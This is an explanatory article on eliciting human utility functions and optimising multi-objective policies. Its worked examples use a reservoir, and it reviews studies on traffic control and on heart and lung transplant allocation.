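Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, used Gaussian processes to test whether pairs are the best thing to ask about. Their program starts after the optimiser has computed a coverage set, and it shows users only achievable outcomes, because impossible ones could waste time and raise false hopes. They compared four types of query:

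- In pairwise queries, the winner of the last comparison meets a new outcome.
- In ranking queries, the user inserts each new outcome into an ordered list of all the earlier ones.
- In clustering queries, the user picks the best outcome and sorts the others into groups.
- In top-rank queries, the user orders only the best few and leaves the others in one group.

The program also used the fact that more of each objective is better. Its initial guess was that utility is a plain average of the objectives. It also added imaginary comparisons, in which every outcome loses to an ideal one with the best score on everything and beats one with the worst score on everything. In simulations with five objectives, the initial guess helped at first but hurt if the program kept it too long. The program did best when it dropped the guess after five queries and kept adding the imaginary comparisons.

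Zintgraf and colleagues simulated users with curved utility functions at two noise levels, with 100 runs per setting. Pairwise queries did worst, especially with high noise. Ranking generally did best, although with high noise it was not significantly better than clustering or top-rank. However, counting queries favors ranking, because inserting a tenth outcome into a list of nine can take four comparisons, while a pairwise query always takes one.

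The researchers then collected responses from 50 people through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant chose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. Participants followed the description of an imaginary person instead of their own preferences, so the researchers could calculate how good each choice was. The researchers left out top-rank queries and gave participants one minute for each of the other three query types.

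In that minute, people answered about 15 pairwise queries but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries. They found about equally good jobs with all three types, so ranking did not show the advantage it had in the simulations. Participants most often felt that the program understood them when they compared pairs. For a real tool, though, they most often preferred ranking, and clustering was the least popular. The researchers suspected that people like to see the new option next to the earlier ones.

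The last test involved a real decision for the city of Amsterdam, which uses simulation software to try out traffic-control settings for critical intersections. The researchers simulated two hours of rush hour in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings, with ten runs each. Eleven objectives measured delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of road user. Removing the Pareto-dominated settings left 75. Two experts from the city then searched for their favourite with both methods, and stopped when they were satisfied.

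| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Started with | Pairs | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 | 20 |
| Ranking queries | 8 | 12 |
| Time on pairs | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Time on ranking | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking. They arrived at the same setting when ranking but at different settings when comparing pairs, so at least one expert's final policy depended on the type of question. The agreement under ranking is encouraging, since two random picks from 75 settings would rarely match, but there were only two experts and no way to know which setting was best for either. The main pattern in the times is that each expert was faster the second time.

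### A preference model that the expert can read

A Gaussian process's recommendations come without a simple explanation for the expert. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a decision tree, which applies simple yes-or-no conditions to divide the outcomes into regions and ranks those regions.

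To build the tree, the program looks for the threshold that best separates preferred outcomes from rejected ones. Suppose the reservoir expert prefers B to C and C to A. An irrigation threshold of 0.5 puts A below the line and the two outcomes preferred to it, B and C, above. The program then splits again at 0.8 to separate B from C. The resulting tree, which an expert can read and object to, ranks irrigation between 0.5 and 0.8 highest, then irrigation above 0.8, then irrigation below 0.5.

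The tree seems to imply that too much water is bad, which is not what the expert meant. It works because, among undominated policies, more irrigation means less energy. If a new turbine changed that relationship, the tree could be badly wrong.

The method alternates between optimisation and questions, so the program doesn't waste computation on policies that don't interest the expert. Quadt and colleagues reviewed about twenty earlier interactive methods and found that most select questions at random, for variety, or always about the current best solution. Only three used active learning, which selects questions by how informative the answers are likely to be. In tests with 50 simulated decision makers per problem, the tree was better than two rival methods at finding the most preferred solution, although its final set of solutions was slightly worse on average.

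These tests had at most five objectives because Quadt and colleagues accept earlier research suggesting that people cannot reliably compare whole outcomes on more than five. The heart study used six objectives and the Amsterdam study eleven, and reducing the number of questions does not make each one easier to answer.

### Requests in everyday language

People often reveal preferences before anyone asks, for instance by requesting a "cheap and clean hotel". *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) treats such a request as a partial ranking of objectives, with price first and cleanliness second. A language model can extract this ranking. The paper assumes that people mention an objective first with probability proportional to e^c, where c is the objective's weight, and then choose the next one from the remaining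 objectives in the same way.

Under this assumption, they prove that requests alone are not enough to find the best option, however many the program collects. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the weights, so adding the same amount to every weight doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose one reservoir expert has weights of 0.1 on energy and 0.3 on irrigation, and another has 1.0 and 1.2. Both would mention irrigation first about 55% of the time. But C is best for the first expert, who cares three times as much about irrigation as about energy, and B is best for the second, who cares about both almost equally.

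Cao and colleagues solve this by also observing how satisfied the user is with each option the program selects. The requests reveal the differences between the weights, and the satisfaction scores provide the remaining information. This suits a hotel website, where the same person books repeatedly and a bad recommendation does little harm. A reservoir operator would have to try policies on real farmers to get the scores, so comparing hypothetical outcomes is more practical there.

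## How is the best policy computed once the utility function is known?

Once an interview or a query program has produced a utility function, the engineer has to find the policy that scores highest on it. Algorithms from the 1950s are enough if the function is a weighted sum, but they can fail if it contains a product, as the function from the reservoir interview does. In that case, the engineer also has to decide whether to average the outcomes before or after applying the function.

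### Solving the problem with a weighted sum

With weights w, the engineer replaces every reward vector r in the model with the single number w·r and leaves the rest of the model alone. The order of weighting and adding makes no difference:

w·E[r₁ + γr₂ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + …]

The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with one objective. Standard algorithms solve it with the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

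V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·[w·r + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the highest expected total from state s onwards, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, r is the reward vector for that step, and the sum runs over all next states. The value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

Take a reservoir with two seasons, no discounting, and a weight of 0.5 on each objective. In summer, a full lake yields 0.3 of energy and 0.6 of irrigation, which is worth 0.45. A low lake yields (0.1, 0.2), which is worth 0.15. In spring the lake is full and the operator has two options:

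- Storing the water yields (0.1, 0) and keeps the lake full. This is worth 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50.
- Running the turbines yields (0.5, 0) and leaves the lake low, unless rain refills it, which has a probability of 30%. This is worth 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.49.

The operator should store the water. If the weight on energy were 0.7, running the turbines would win by 0.56 to 0.46.

For longer problems, a program can start with a guess for every state's value, apply the equation to all the states, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95 about 90 passes reduce it to 1% of its original size. The reservoir problem has 5¹²⁰ policies, but with 120 states and five actions, each pass covers only 600 state-action pairs. Roijers and colleagues note that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic (it never randomises) and stationary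 (it depends only on the current state).

### Why a non-linear function breaks the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation ignores the past. This is harmless when utility is a weighted sum, because the rewards received so far add the same amount to every option. It is not harmless for the function from the reservoir interview:

u = 0.4e + 0.3i + 0.3ei

Suppose spring yields (0.5, 0), with a utility of 0.2, and summer yields (0, 0.5), with a utility of 0.15. These utilities add up to 0.35, but the year's total, (0.5, 0.5), has a utility of 0.425. The extra 0.075 comes from the product term, which is zero in each season alone. Hayes and colleagues explain that many reinforcement learning methods cannot handle such functions because the utility of past and future rewards together is not the sum of their separate utilities.

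The best action can therefore depend on what has already happened. Suppose the operator can use the summer water for the turbines, which yields (0.5, 0), or for the farmers, which yields (0, 0.5). The table shows the utility of the whole year:

| Spring result | Summer water to the turbines | Summer water to the farmers |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.400 | **0.425** |
| (0, 0.5) | **0.425** | 0.300 |

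A policy that depends only on the month and the water level has to choose the same column in both rows.

Applying u to each season's rewards and adding up the results gives an ordinary decision process, but it optimises the wrong thing. A balanced year would count as 0.35 and a year with all the water in the turbines as 0.40, which reverses the expert's ranking. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, say that this approach suits problems where the harm happens within a single step. In their example of a car hitting something, the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of one impact, and many light bumps do not add up to a crash.

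### Average utility or utility of the average

When chance affects the results, there are two ways to apply the utility function. Let R be the total reward vector from one run of the policy, so that its average E[R] is the policy's value vector.

- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) = E[u(R)]. This applies the function to each run and then averages.
- Scalarised expected returns (SER) = u(E[R]). This averages the runs and then applies the function.

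D and E are two new policies for the reservoir, and a run lasts one year. D yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and E always yields (0.45, 0.45).

| Policy | Average result | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.350 | **0.425** |
| E | (0.45, 0.45) | **0.376** | 0.376 |

D never produces a balanced year. Its good years for energy have a utility of 0.4 and its good years for irrigation 0.3, so its ESR is 0.35. Its SER is higher because D is balanced on average. With a weighted sum, ESR and SER agree, and D scores 0.5 and E scores 0.45 under both, whatever the weights.

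Mertens and colleagues recommend SER when the same policy runs many times and the user cares about the overall result, such as when a company processes many videos every day and wants low average power use and delay. They recommend ESR when each run matters on its own, such as when a patient will go through a treatment only once. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. SER is appropriate if the employer is flexible, because early days can make up for late ones, while ESR is appropriate if the employer fines every late arrival.

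For a reservoir, the choice depends on how long a period the users can average over. Suppose utility depends on the average result over n years, and D's result is random and independent from year to year. D's expected utility is then 0.425 − 0.075/n, which is 0.35 for one year, 0.388 for two and 0.418 for ten. D is already better than E when n is 2. SER is the limit as n grows. It is a reasonable approximation if farmers can get through a dry summer on savings, but not if one dry summer bankrupts them.

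Mertens and colleagues tested how much the criterion matters in a simulated workplace, where three employees of different skill share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. They used a utility function that falls steeply once an employee's monthly dose passes about 400 units, and it produced different schedules under ESR and SER. Under ESR, the program rotated the tasks and kept everybody's monthly dose near the threshold. Under SER, it gave the least skilled employee more exposure to protect the other two. A third program, which applied a separate function to each day's dose, mostly left people on the tasks that matched their skills. The problem was small and invented, with three training runs per method, so the results show that the criterion can matter but not how often it does.

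### Asking the right questions for each criterion

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about average utility, so questions about lotteries over single outcomes yield a function for ESR. In the reservoir interview, the lottery prizes were single years. If the engineer then uses the function for SER, D gets a score of 0.425, although the better of its two possible years has a utility of only 0.4. The expert's answers do not support that score, because someone whose preferences satisfy the independence axiom never prefers a gamble to its best prize.

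Eliciting a utility function for SER requires asking the expert about long-run averages, such as whether 30 years averaging (0.5, 0.5) are better than 30 years averaging (0.9, 0.1). The expert doesn't need to consider gambles, because SER compares value vectors as if they were sure outcomes, and the function only has to rank those vectors correctly.

Confusing ESR with SER can hide what the expert wants to avoid. Suppose the expert fears dry summers, and lotteries over single years show that the utility of a year's irrigation is the square root of the fraction delivered. A policy that delivers full irrigation in half the years and none in the others has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that delivers a steady 0.45 scores 0.67. Under SER, the engineer would instead take the square root of the first policy's average irrigation, which is 0.71, and rate it above the steady policy. Conversely,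 if u describes the expert's preferences over long-run averages, the expert prefers the first policy, but an engineer who optimises ESR will choose the steady one.

The analyst therefore has to choose the criterion before questioning the expert, just as Keeney had to tell Nair which period to consider. A weighted sum avoids this issue, but it fits only a risk-neutral expert.

### Adding the running total to the state

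Under ESR, the past matters only through the rewards accumulated so far, so adding this running total to the state restores an ordinary decision process. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, use the increase in utility at each step as the reward:

new reward = u(total so far + r) − u(total so far)

In the two-season example, a spring result of (0.5, 0) earns a reward of 0.2. Giving the summer water to the turbines would then add 0.2, and giving it to the farmers would add 0.225. When the program adds up the rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, so the sum equals the utility of the whole year.

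*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows when planning with a running total (the "stock") is certain to succeed. The method stores the whole probability distribution of future rewards for each state instead of only the average. It can optimise any expected utility if the process ends after a fixed number of steps without discounting.

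With discounting, the utility function must also keep the same ranking of options when all the results are multiplied by the factor γ. The reservoir function does not meet this condition. Its utility is higher at (0.5, 0.5) than at (1, 0), 0.425 to 0.400, but after both results are halved it is lower at (0.25, 0.25) than at (0.5, 0), 0.194 to 0.200. The order reverses because the product term shrinks faster than the others. For a reservoir plan that covers one year, the simplest solution is not to discount within the year.

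If the process can go on forever, Ávila Pires and colleagues also require that a small change in the results never causes a jump in utility. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait, and its utility is 1 if the discounted total is above zero and 0 if not. Waiting one more step never lowers the utility, because even a very late reward is still above zero after discounting. But an agent that always waits gets nothing. Whether a weaker condition would also rule out such failures is an open question.

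The main difficulty is the size of the state space. With 120 combinations of water level and month, and running totals for energy and irrigation rounded to 100 levels each, there are 1.2 million states. With six objectives there would be 120 trillion. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) uses both the time and the running total to compute an approximately optimal policy for smooth utility functions. For a fixed number of objectives, the running time is pseudopolynomial, meaning it grows polynomially with the values of the numbers involved. The guarantee is therefore most useful when there are few objectives.

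### Mixing policies to improve the average

Under SER, a random mixture of policies can be better than any of its parts. Suppose one reservoir policy always yields (1, 0) and another always yields (0, 1). If the operator chooses the first with probability q each year, the SER is 0.3 + 0.4q − 0.3q². This peaks at 0.433 when q = 2/3, compared with 0.400 for the first policy alone and 0.300 for the second. The gain can be negligible. For the original policies A, B and C, the best mixture uses A in one year out of six and B in the others, and its SER is only 0.001 higher than B's. Mixing never helps under ESR, because a mixture's ESR is the average of its parts' ESRs.

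Roijers and colleagues explain that mixtures make SER easier to optimise because, for every possible policy, some mixture of deterministic stationary policies is at least as good on every objective. Each policy in the mixture is optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives, so the engineer can solve a series of ordinary decision processes with different weights and then look for the best probabilities for mixing the resulting policies.

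Randomising raises practical objections. Hayes and colleagues argue that no one should consider a policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and draining the reservoir, even if its other outcomes are excellent. Roijers and colleagues add that it may be unethical to decide medical treatment by a coin flip. The operator also has to repeat the draw, because if a random draw in the first year puts the turbines first forever, the farmers never get the average outcome that justified the mixture.

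Alternating between actions can achieve a similar balance without randomness. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapted from a 1982 paper by White, three actions yield rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives a value vector of (10, 10), while alternating between the first two gives (15.8, 14.2). The alternating policy isn't stationary, because the operator has to keep track of which action is next.

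Planners can also optimise SER directly. Kim and colleagues point out that planners cannot judge an action state by state, because its contribution to the utility depends on the average results of the whole policy. Instead, they work with the frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. The value vector is a weighted sum of these frequencies. If the utility function is concave, meaning that a mixture of two value vectors is never worth less than the same mixture of their utilities, convex optimisation finds the best frequencies, and the policy follows directly from them. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies this broader class of problems, which includes ordinary reinforcement learning with a weighted sum as a special case.

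The reservoir function isn't concave because of its product term, but this is easy to fix. Adding 0.4 to it gives

u + 0.4 = (1 + e)(0.4 + 0.3i)

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is log(1 + e) + log(0.4 + 0.3i), which is concave. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking of value vectors, so the best policy under SER stays the same. The trick does not work for ESR, where transforming the function changes the expert's attitude to risk.

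### Policies that no weights can select

Since weighted sums are so much easier to optimise, an engineer may be tempted to use one as an approximation and adjust the weights until the policy looks right. For some policies, no weights will work. Suppose the operator rules out randomising and taking turns, and has three policies to choose from:

| Result | Utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.400 | w |
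| (0, 1) | 0.300 | 1 − w |
| (0.48, 0.48) | **0.405** | 0.48 |

The balanced policy has the highest utility, but a weighted sum never selects it because either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5. As the engineer raises w past 0.5, the result jumps from all irrigation to all energy. *gTLO* (2022) explains that weighted sums can find only policies in the convex regions of the Pareto front. The balanced policy lies in a dent between the other two. The original policies A, B and C have no such dent, because B lies above the straight line from A to C.

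Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with a second mineral, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no prices for the two minerals would make it the most profitable.

The dent doesn't matter under SER if mixtures are allowed. Choosing at random between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the best proportion gives a utility of 0.433, compared with 0.405 for the balanced policy. The weakness of weighted sums therefore matters under ESR, and under SER when the policy has to be deterministic.

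### Learning the policy from samples

The methods so far require a model of the reservoir. When the model is unknown or too large to solve exactly, reinforcement learning can estimate the quantities it needs from sample runs. Policy-gradient methods repeatedly make small changes to the policy in the direction that seems to increase utility. Under SER, each step resembles a weighted-sum problem, with weights that depend on the current averages. If the reservoir averages (0.2, 0.95), utility rises at a rate of 0.685 per unit of energy and 0.36 per unit of irrigation, so the program shifts water towards the turbines. In the best mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), both weights are 0.5, and shifting more water would not increase utility.

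The program estimates the averages from samples, which biases the weights. Suppose the weight on energy is 1/e and the true average of e is 0.5, so the correct weight is 2. If half the samples give 0.4 and half give 0.6, the average of the estimated weights is 2.08. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that because of this bias, earlier policy-gradient methods needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to get within ε of the best utility, so halving the error took 16 times as many samples. The paper's algorithm usually draws a few runs but occasionally draws a large batch and uses it to correct the bias. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, so halving the error takes four times as many. That rate matches the best possible for ordinary reinforcement learning.

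They also prove that a simpler algorithm reaches the same rate if the utility function is smooth enough, as the logarithm of the reservoir function is. Both results require a concave function and apply to SER. An earlier algorithm by Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) has a regret bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of steps but grows in proportion to the number of states, which makes the algorithm less useful for large problems.

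Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how well those actions will turn out. For ESR, both need the running total. According to *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025), existing policy-based methods have many settings to tune, learn inefficiently, vary a lot between runs and often end with a sub-optimal policy. The paper proposes a critic that estimates utility directly. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues instead developed MO-CDQN, which learns the distribution of results for each action. They proved that it converges to the best ESR if small changes in the results never cause jumps in utility.

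Tree search postpones most of the computation until the operator has to act. From the current state, the program simulates many possible sequences of actions and events, adds the rewards from each to the total so far, and applies the utility function to the final total. It then takes the first action of the most promising branch and repeats the search at the next step. This method doesn't need a Bellman equation or a policy for states that never occur, but it does need a simulator and enough computing time for every decision. Twelve monthly choices among five gate settings give 244 million sequences of actions, before counting differences in rainfall, so the program can examine only a sample.

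Kim and colleagues developed AETDICE for cases where the engineer has only recorded data and can't try out new actions. In one test, a simulated taxi had to treat two groups of passengers fairly. The ESR policy served both groups in every run, while the SER policy served one randomly chosen group per run and so was fair only on average. In a navigation task with three objectives, the SER policy had higher average returns, but its results varied much more from run to run. AETDICE can't go beyond its data, so the recordings have to cover the relevant running totals as well as the relevant states, which is harder with more objectives.

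AETDICE can also apply one function to each run and another to the averages. This would suit a reservoir expert who worries about individual dry summers and also wants the long-run benefits shared fairly. Another test shows that an optimiser maximises the function exactly as given. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to maximise a measure of forward progress relative to effort. When the measure strongly emphasised saving effort, the robot adopted a crouched gait and fell in 21.3% of runs. Adding a term for staying upright reduced this to 1.7%.

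## What happened when the whole procedure was applied to heart transplants?

In the heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues, respondents compared the results of whole transplant systems instead of choosing between patients. A choice between two patients would have mixed their values with guesses about consequences. Someone who would give a heart to a very sick patient rather than a healthier one may think that the sickest deserve rescue, or may believe that this rule saves the most years of life overall. The choice alone doesn't show which reason the person had, and the belief about years of life can be wrong, because a very sick patient may live only a short time after the operation.

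### Continuous distribution

The official American rules for some organs come closer to the patient-by-patient approach. In 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting lists, began to replace rules that sort patients into groups with a system called continuous distribution. Each patient gets a score for every organ on offer, and the patient with the highest score comes first. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, give a simplified version:

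score = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × proximity + w₃ × pediatric

The score is a policy because it determines who gets the organ. It looks like a linear utility function, but urgency and proximity are attributes of one patient, not results of the whole system.

To help set the weights, the OPTN uses the analytic hierarchy process, asking the public which of two attributes matters more, all else being equal. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports that the exercise for hearts drew 702 responses. Medical urgency received 37.4% of the weight, being a child 23.7%, good outcomes after the transplant about 6%, and being very near the donor hospital about 3%. Patients, the general public and three groups of professionals all ranked the attributes in the same order.

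The OPTN's heart committee thought that 3% looked low, given how much effort goes into making organ placement more efficient, and asked the public to explain. But participants could not have known how a 3% weight would affect flight distances or deaths. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues point out in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that even specialists need slow simulations to find out. The kidney rules took a decade and more than 30 simulated options to develop.

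The committees look at outcomes before they settle the weights. For lungs, Valapour explains that preference exercises determined the 15% weight for biological attributes such as blood type, but that the committee wanted more analysis before it weighted urgency, survival and placement efficiency. Papalexopoulos and colleagues therefore plotted simulated waiting-list deaths against the distance that lungs travel. Reducing the weight on placement efficiency below about 10% made lungs travel farther but saved few additional patients, while raising it above 10% quickly increased deaths. The committee chose 10%, and the new lung rules took effect in March 2023.

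Zilberstein and colleagues criticise continuous distribution for asking about means instead of ends. That criticism fits the public exercises, but the lung committee chose 10% based on a judgement about deaths and distance. The committee still had no utility function to optimise, and its analysts searched only among weighted sums of the attributes already chosen.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, found that more organs were going to patients out of the official order after the lung rules changed. In November 2025 the OPTN's board took emergency action to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15%. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the change should shorten journeys and improve compliance. All other weights fell in proportion, so the weight on waiting-list survival went from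 25% to 23.6%. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, objected that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that modelling predicted more deaths among patients who are hard to match. The curve of deaths against distance could not have settled this dispute, because it did not include compliance.

HRSA also stopped all new work on continuous distribution, including the version for hearts (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). Members of the heart committee feared for their patients' safety and agreed to write to the board (OPTN, 2025).

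### The objectives and the comparison screen

Zilberstein and colleagues used six objectives:

- Life-years gained per donor heart. A patient who would live one year on the waiting list and eleven with the heart gains ten.
- Survival on the waiting list, measured as the share of patients without a transplant who are alive a year after joining.
- The share of patients who receive a heart within a year of joining.
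- The transplant rate among patients from economically distressed communities.
- The transplant rate among patients who are biologically hard to match, because they have blood type O or antibodies against more than half of donors.
- The average distance that a heart travels.

Each query showed two systems side by side, with their six results in ordinary units, yearly totals and the differences between the systems. Respondents could prefer either option or answer "too close to call", and could add a written explanation. In one example, Option B gained 0.7 more life-years per donor than Option A and had higher waiting-list survival (67.4% versus 53.5%), but its transplant rate for patients from distressed communities was about 5.5 percentage points lower.

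The death counts on that screen don't seem to fit the definitions. Option A's transplant rate of 77.1% corresponds to 3,857 transplants a year, which implies about 5,000 patients. But the screen also showed 2,324 deaths, which brings the total to more than 5,000. The program appears to have applied the death rate to everyone on the list, although the rate covers only patients without a transplant. For those patients alone, Option B would prevent about 130 deaths a year, while the screen showed 692. Respondents who relied on the counts may have given waiting-list survival too much weight.

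### The respondents and their weights

The respondents came from academic communities, and the researchers did not select them for knowledge of transplants. Twenty-six people finished, of whom 16 were 35 or younger, 14 had a doctorate and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. The researchers excluded another 22 who gave up, after 8.3 queries on average. If these people left because they found the trade-offs too hard or objected to making them, the results leave out those reactions.

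Zilberstein and colleagues describe their 26 respondents as comparable in number to the large American heart transplant centres, but the comparison is not relevant because no respondent represented a centre. The study therefore split the role of the domain expert between clinicians, who helped choose the objectives, and other people, who supplied the weights.

The hybrid query algorithm needed 39.8 queries per person on average, with a minimum of 17 and a maximum of 74. The table shows the resulting weights:

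| Objective | Scale, from worst to best | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Waiting-list survival | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
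| Distance per heart | 1,000 to 0 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weights depend on the ranges, as in any swing-weighting interview. One more life-year per donor is worth 0.37/17, or about 0.022, the same as 4 percentage points of waiting-list survival or 540 miles of travel.

The 0.37 for life-years is not directly comparable to the 6% for good transplant outcomes in the official exercise. Life-years gained depend on how soon the patient would die without a heart as well as on how long they would live with one, so this objective also covers part of what the official exercise counted as urgency.

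The respondents disagreed a lot. For hard-to-match patients, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than the mean. Since no weight can be negative, this suggests that most respondents gave this objective little weight and a few gave it a great deal.

### How well the weighted sum predicted answers

The fitted functions correctly predicted 75.8% of the respondents' answers to the ten extra check queries. An answer of "too close to call" counted as correctly predicted only if the function gave both options exactly the same utility, which almost never happens. Excluding the 12 answers of this kind, the functions predicted 80.0% correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

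Zilberstein and colleagues also report 93.6% when they ignore errors of up to 0.1 in utility, so most of the wrong predictions concerned close calls. But 0.1 is a wide margin for choosing a policy, because the best two practical policies in the study differ by only 0.011.

To find out whether a weighted sum is too simple, the researchers gave three language models each respondent's earlier answers and written explanations, and had the models predict the ten check answers. A language model can pick up a threshold or an absolute priority that a weighted sum misses. Thirteen respondents had written at least one explanation, which left 130 answers to predict:

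| Method | Correct predictions (best of the three language models) |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum alone | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 73.1% |
| Language model that also sees the weighted sum's prediction | 79.2% |
| Weighted sum for clear cases, language model for close ones | 77.7% |

The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers out of 130, so it does not establish that the weighted sum is better. But these models did not improve on it, and Zilberstein and colleagues take this as support for linear utility. That support is indirect, because a language model may fail to predict a non-linear preference that exists. Fitting another form, such as the multiplicative one, to the same answers would be a more direct test.

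### Training and testing the policy

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and optimised a policy for the average. They used a simulator that replays historical records of donor hearts, new patients and changes in patients' health. The simulator covers only adults, and a heart can go only to a patient with a compatible blood type within 1,000 nautical miles.

The researchers first used an integer program, which searches over yes-or-no decisions, to calculate the best allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of every donor and patient still to come in those months. They then trained a neural network to imitate these choices without that knowledge. When a heart arrives, the policy adds a correction from the network to each patient's predicted life-years gained to account for the other five objectives, then picks the patient with the highest total.

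The test ran from April to December 2019, which the network had not seen. It compared the optimised policy with three others:

- The current rules place patients in 68 tiers according to urgency, blood match and distance, and go through the tiers in order. For example, a patient of urgency status 4 who is 200 nautical miles away comes before a more urgent status 3 patient who is 300 away. Within a tier, the longest wait comes first.
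- The greedy rule always picks the patient with the most predicted life-years gained.
- The hindsight optimum again knows the future, so no real policy can be expected to match it.

| | Current rules | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight | Utility gain, optimised over current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 | +0.121 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% | +0.001 |
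| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% | +0.004 |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% | +0.011 |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | +0.002 |
| Miles per donor | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 | −0.005 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 | +0.133 |
| Share of hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | |

Each entry in the last column is the change, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, multiplied by its mean weight. The entries do not add up exactly because of rounding.

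The optimised policy beat the current rules on five objectives, but its hearts travelled 121 miles farther on average, so the current rules are not Pareto-dominated. Longer journeys are also medically risky, because a heart normally survives less than four hours outside the body. Travel distance had a weight of only 0.04, so the optimisation penalised longer journeys very little. HRSA's change to the lung rules, by contrast, favoured shorter journeys.

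### What the ratios measure

The scores of 0.95 and 0.66 were both calculated with the elicited utility function. The optimiser did well at maximising that function, and the current rules, which clinicians wrote without any such function, did not. These scores can't establish that the function describes what people want, because an optimiser could reach 0.95 on a function with random weights. The evidence for the function itself is the agreement on the check queries.

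The ratios also depend on where the utility scale starts, which is arbitrary. In the queries, a distance of 1,000 miles scored 0 and no travel scored 1. The published policy utilities fit the published weights only if distance is scored from −1 to 0 instead. Using the scale from the queries adds 0.04 to every policy's utility, which raises the ratio for the current rules from 0.66 to 0.69 and leaves the ratio for the optimised policy at 0.95.

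To avoid this problem, we can measure how much of the gap between the current rules and the hindsight optimum each policy closes. The optimised policy closed 84% of the gap and the greedy rule closed 77%. The greedy rule needs no elicitation, so most of the improvement did not depend on asking anyone about trade-offs.

About nine-tenths of the gain over the current rules came from life-years, so the comparison hardly depends on the exact weights. If the other five weights keep their proportions, distance would need a weight above 0.54 for the current rules to score higher. The weights matter more for the choice between the greedy and the optimised policy. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised policy raised the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from distressed communities and by 3.3 points for those who are hard to match. But it gave up 0.11 life-years per donor,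 so someone who cares only about life-years would choose the greedy policy.

The life-years are predictions from Cox models, a standard statistical method for survival times, which the researchers fitted to about 60,000 transplants and 120,000 records of survival on the waiting list. The greedy and optimised policies use these predictions to choose patients, and the test uses the same predictions to count the life-years gained. If a model is too optimistic about some kind of patient, both policies will favour such patients, and the test will count years that nobody would live. The current rules do not use the predictions, so they do not benefit in this way. The models also used records up to 2022, which include the test months. An increase from 4.53 to 10.10 years is so large that it needs to be checked against actual survival, which is impossible in a simulation of transplants that never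 took place.

### Averages and hypothetical systems

Zilberstein and colleagues give two reasons for averaging the weights. First, if every individual's weights are accurate to within 0.05, so is their average. Second, the policy that maximises the averaged function also maximises the respondents' average utility. The second reason assumes that utilities are comparable between people. The researchers make them comparable by scaling every respondent's weight vector to the same length, which is a convention rather than a measurement.

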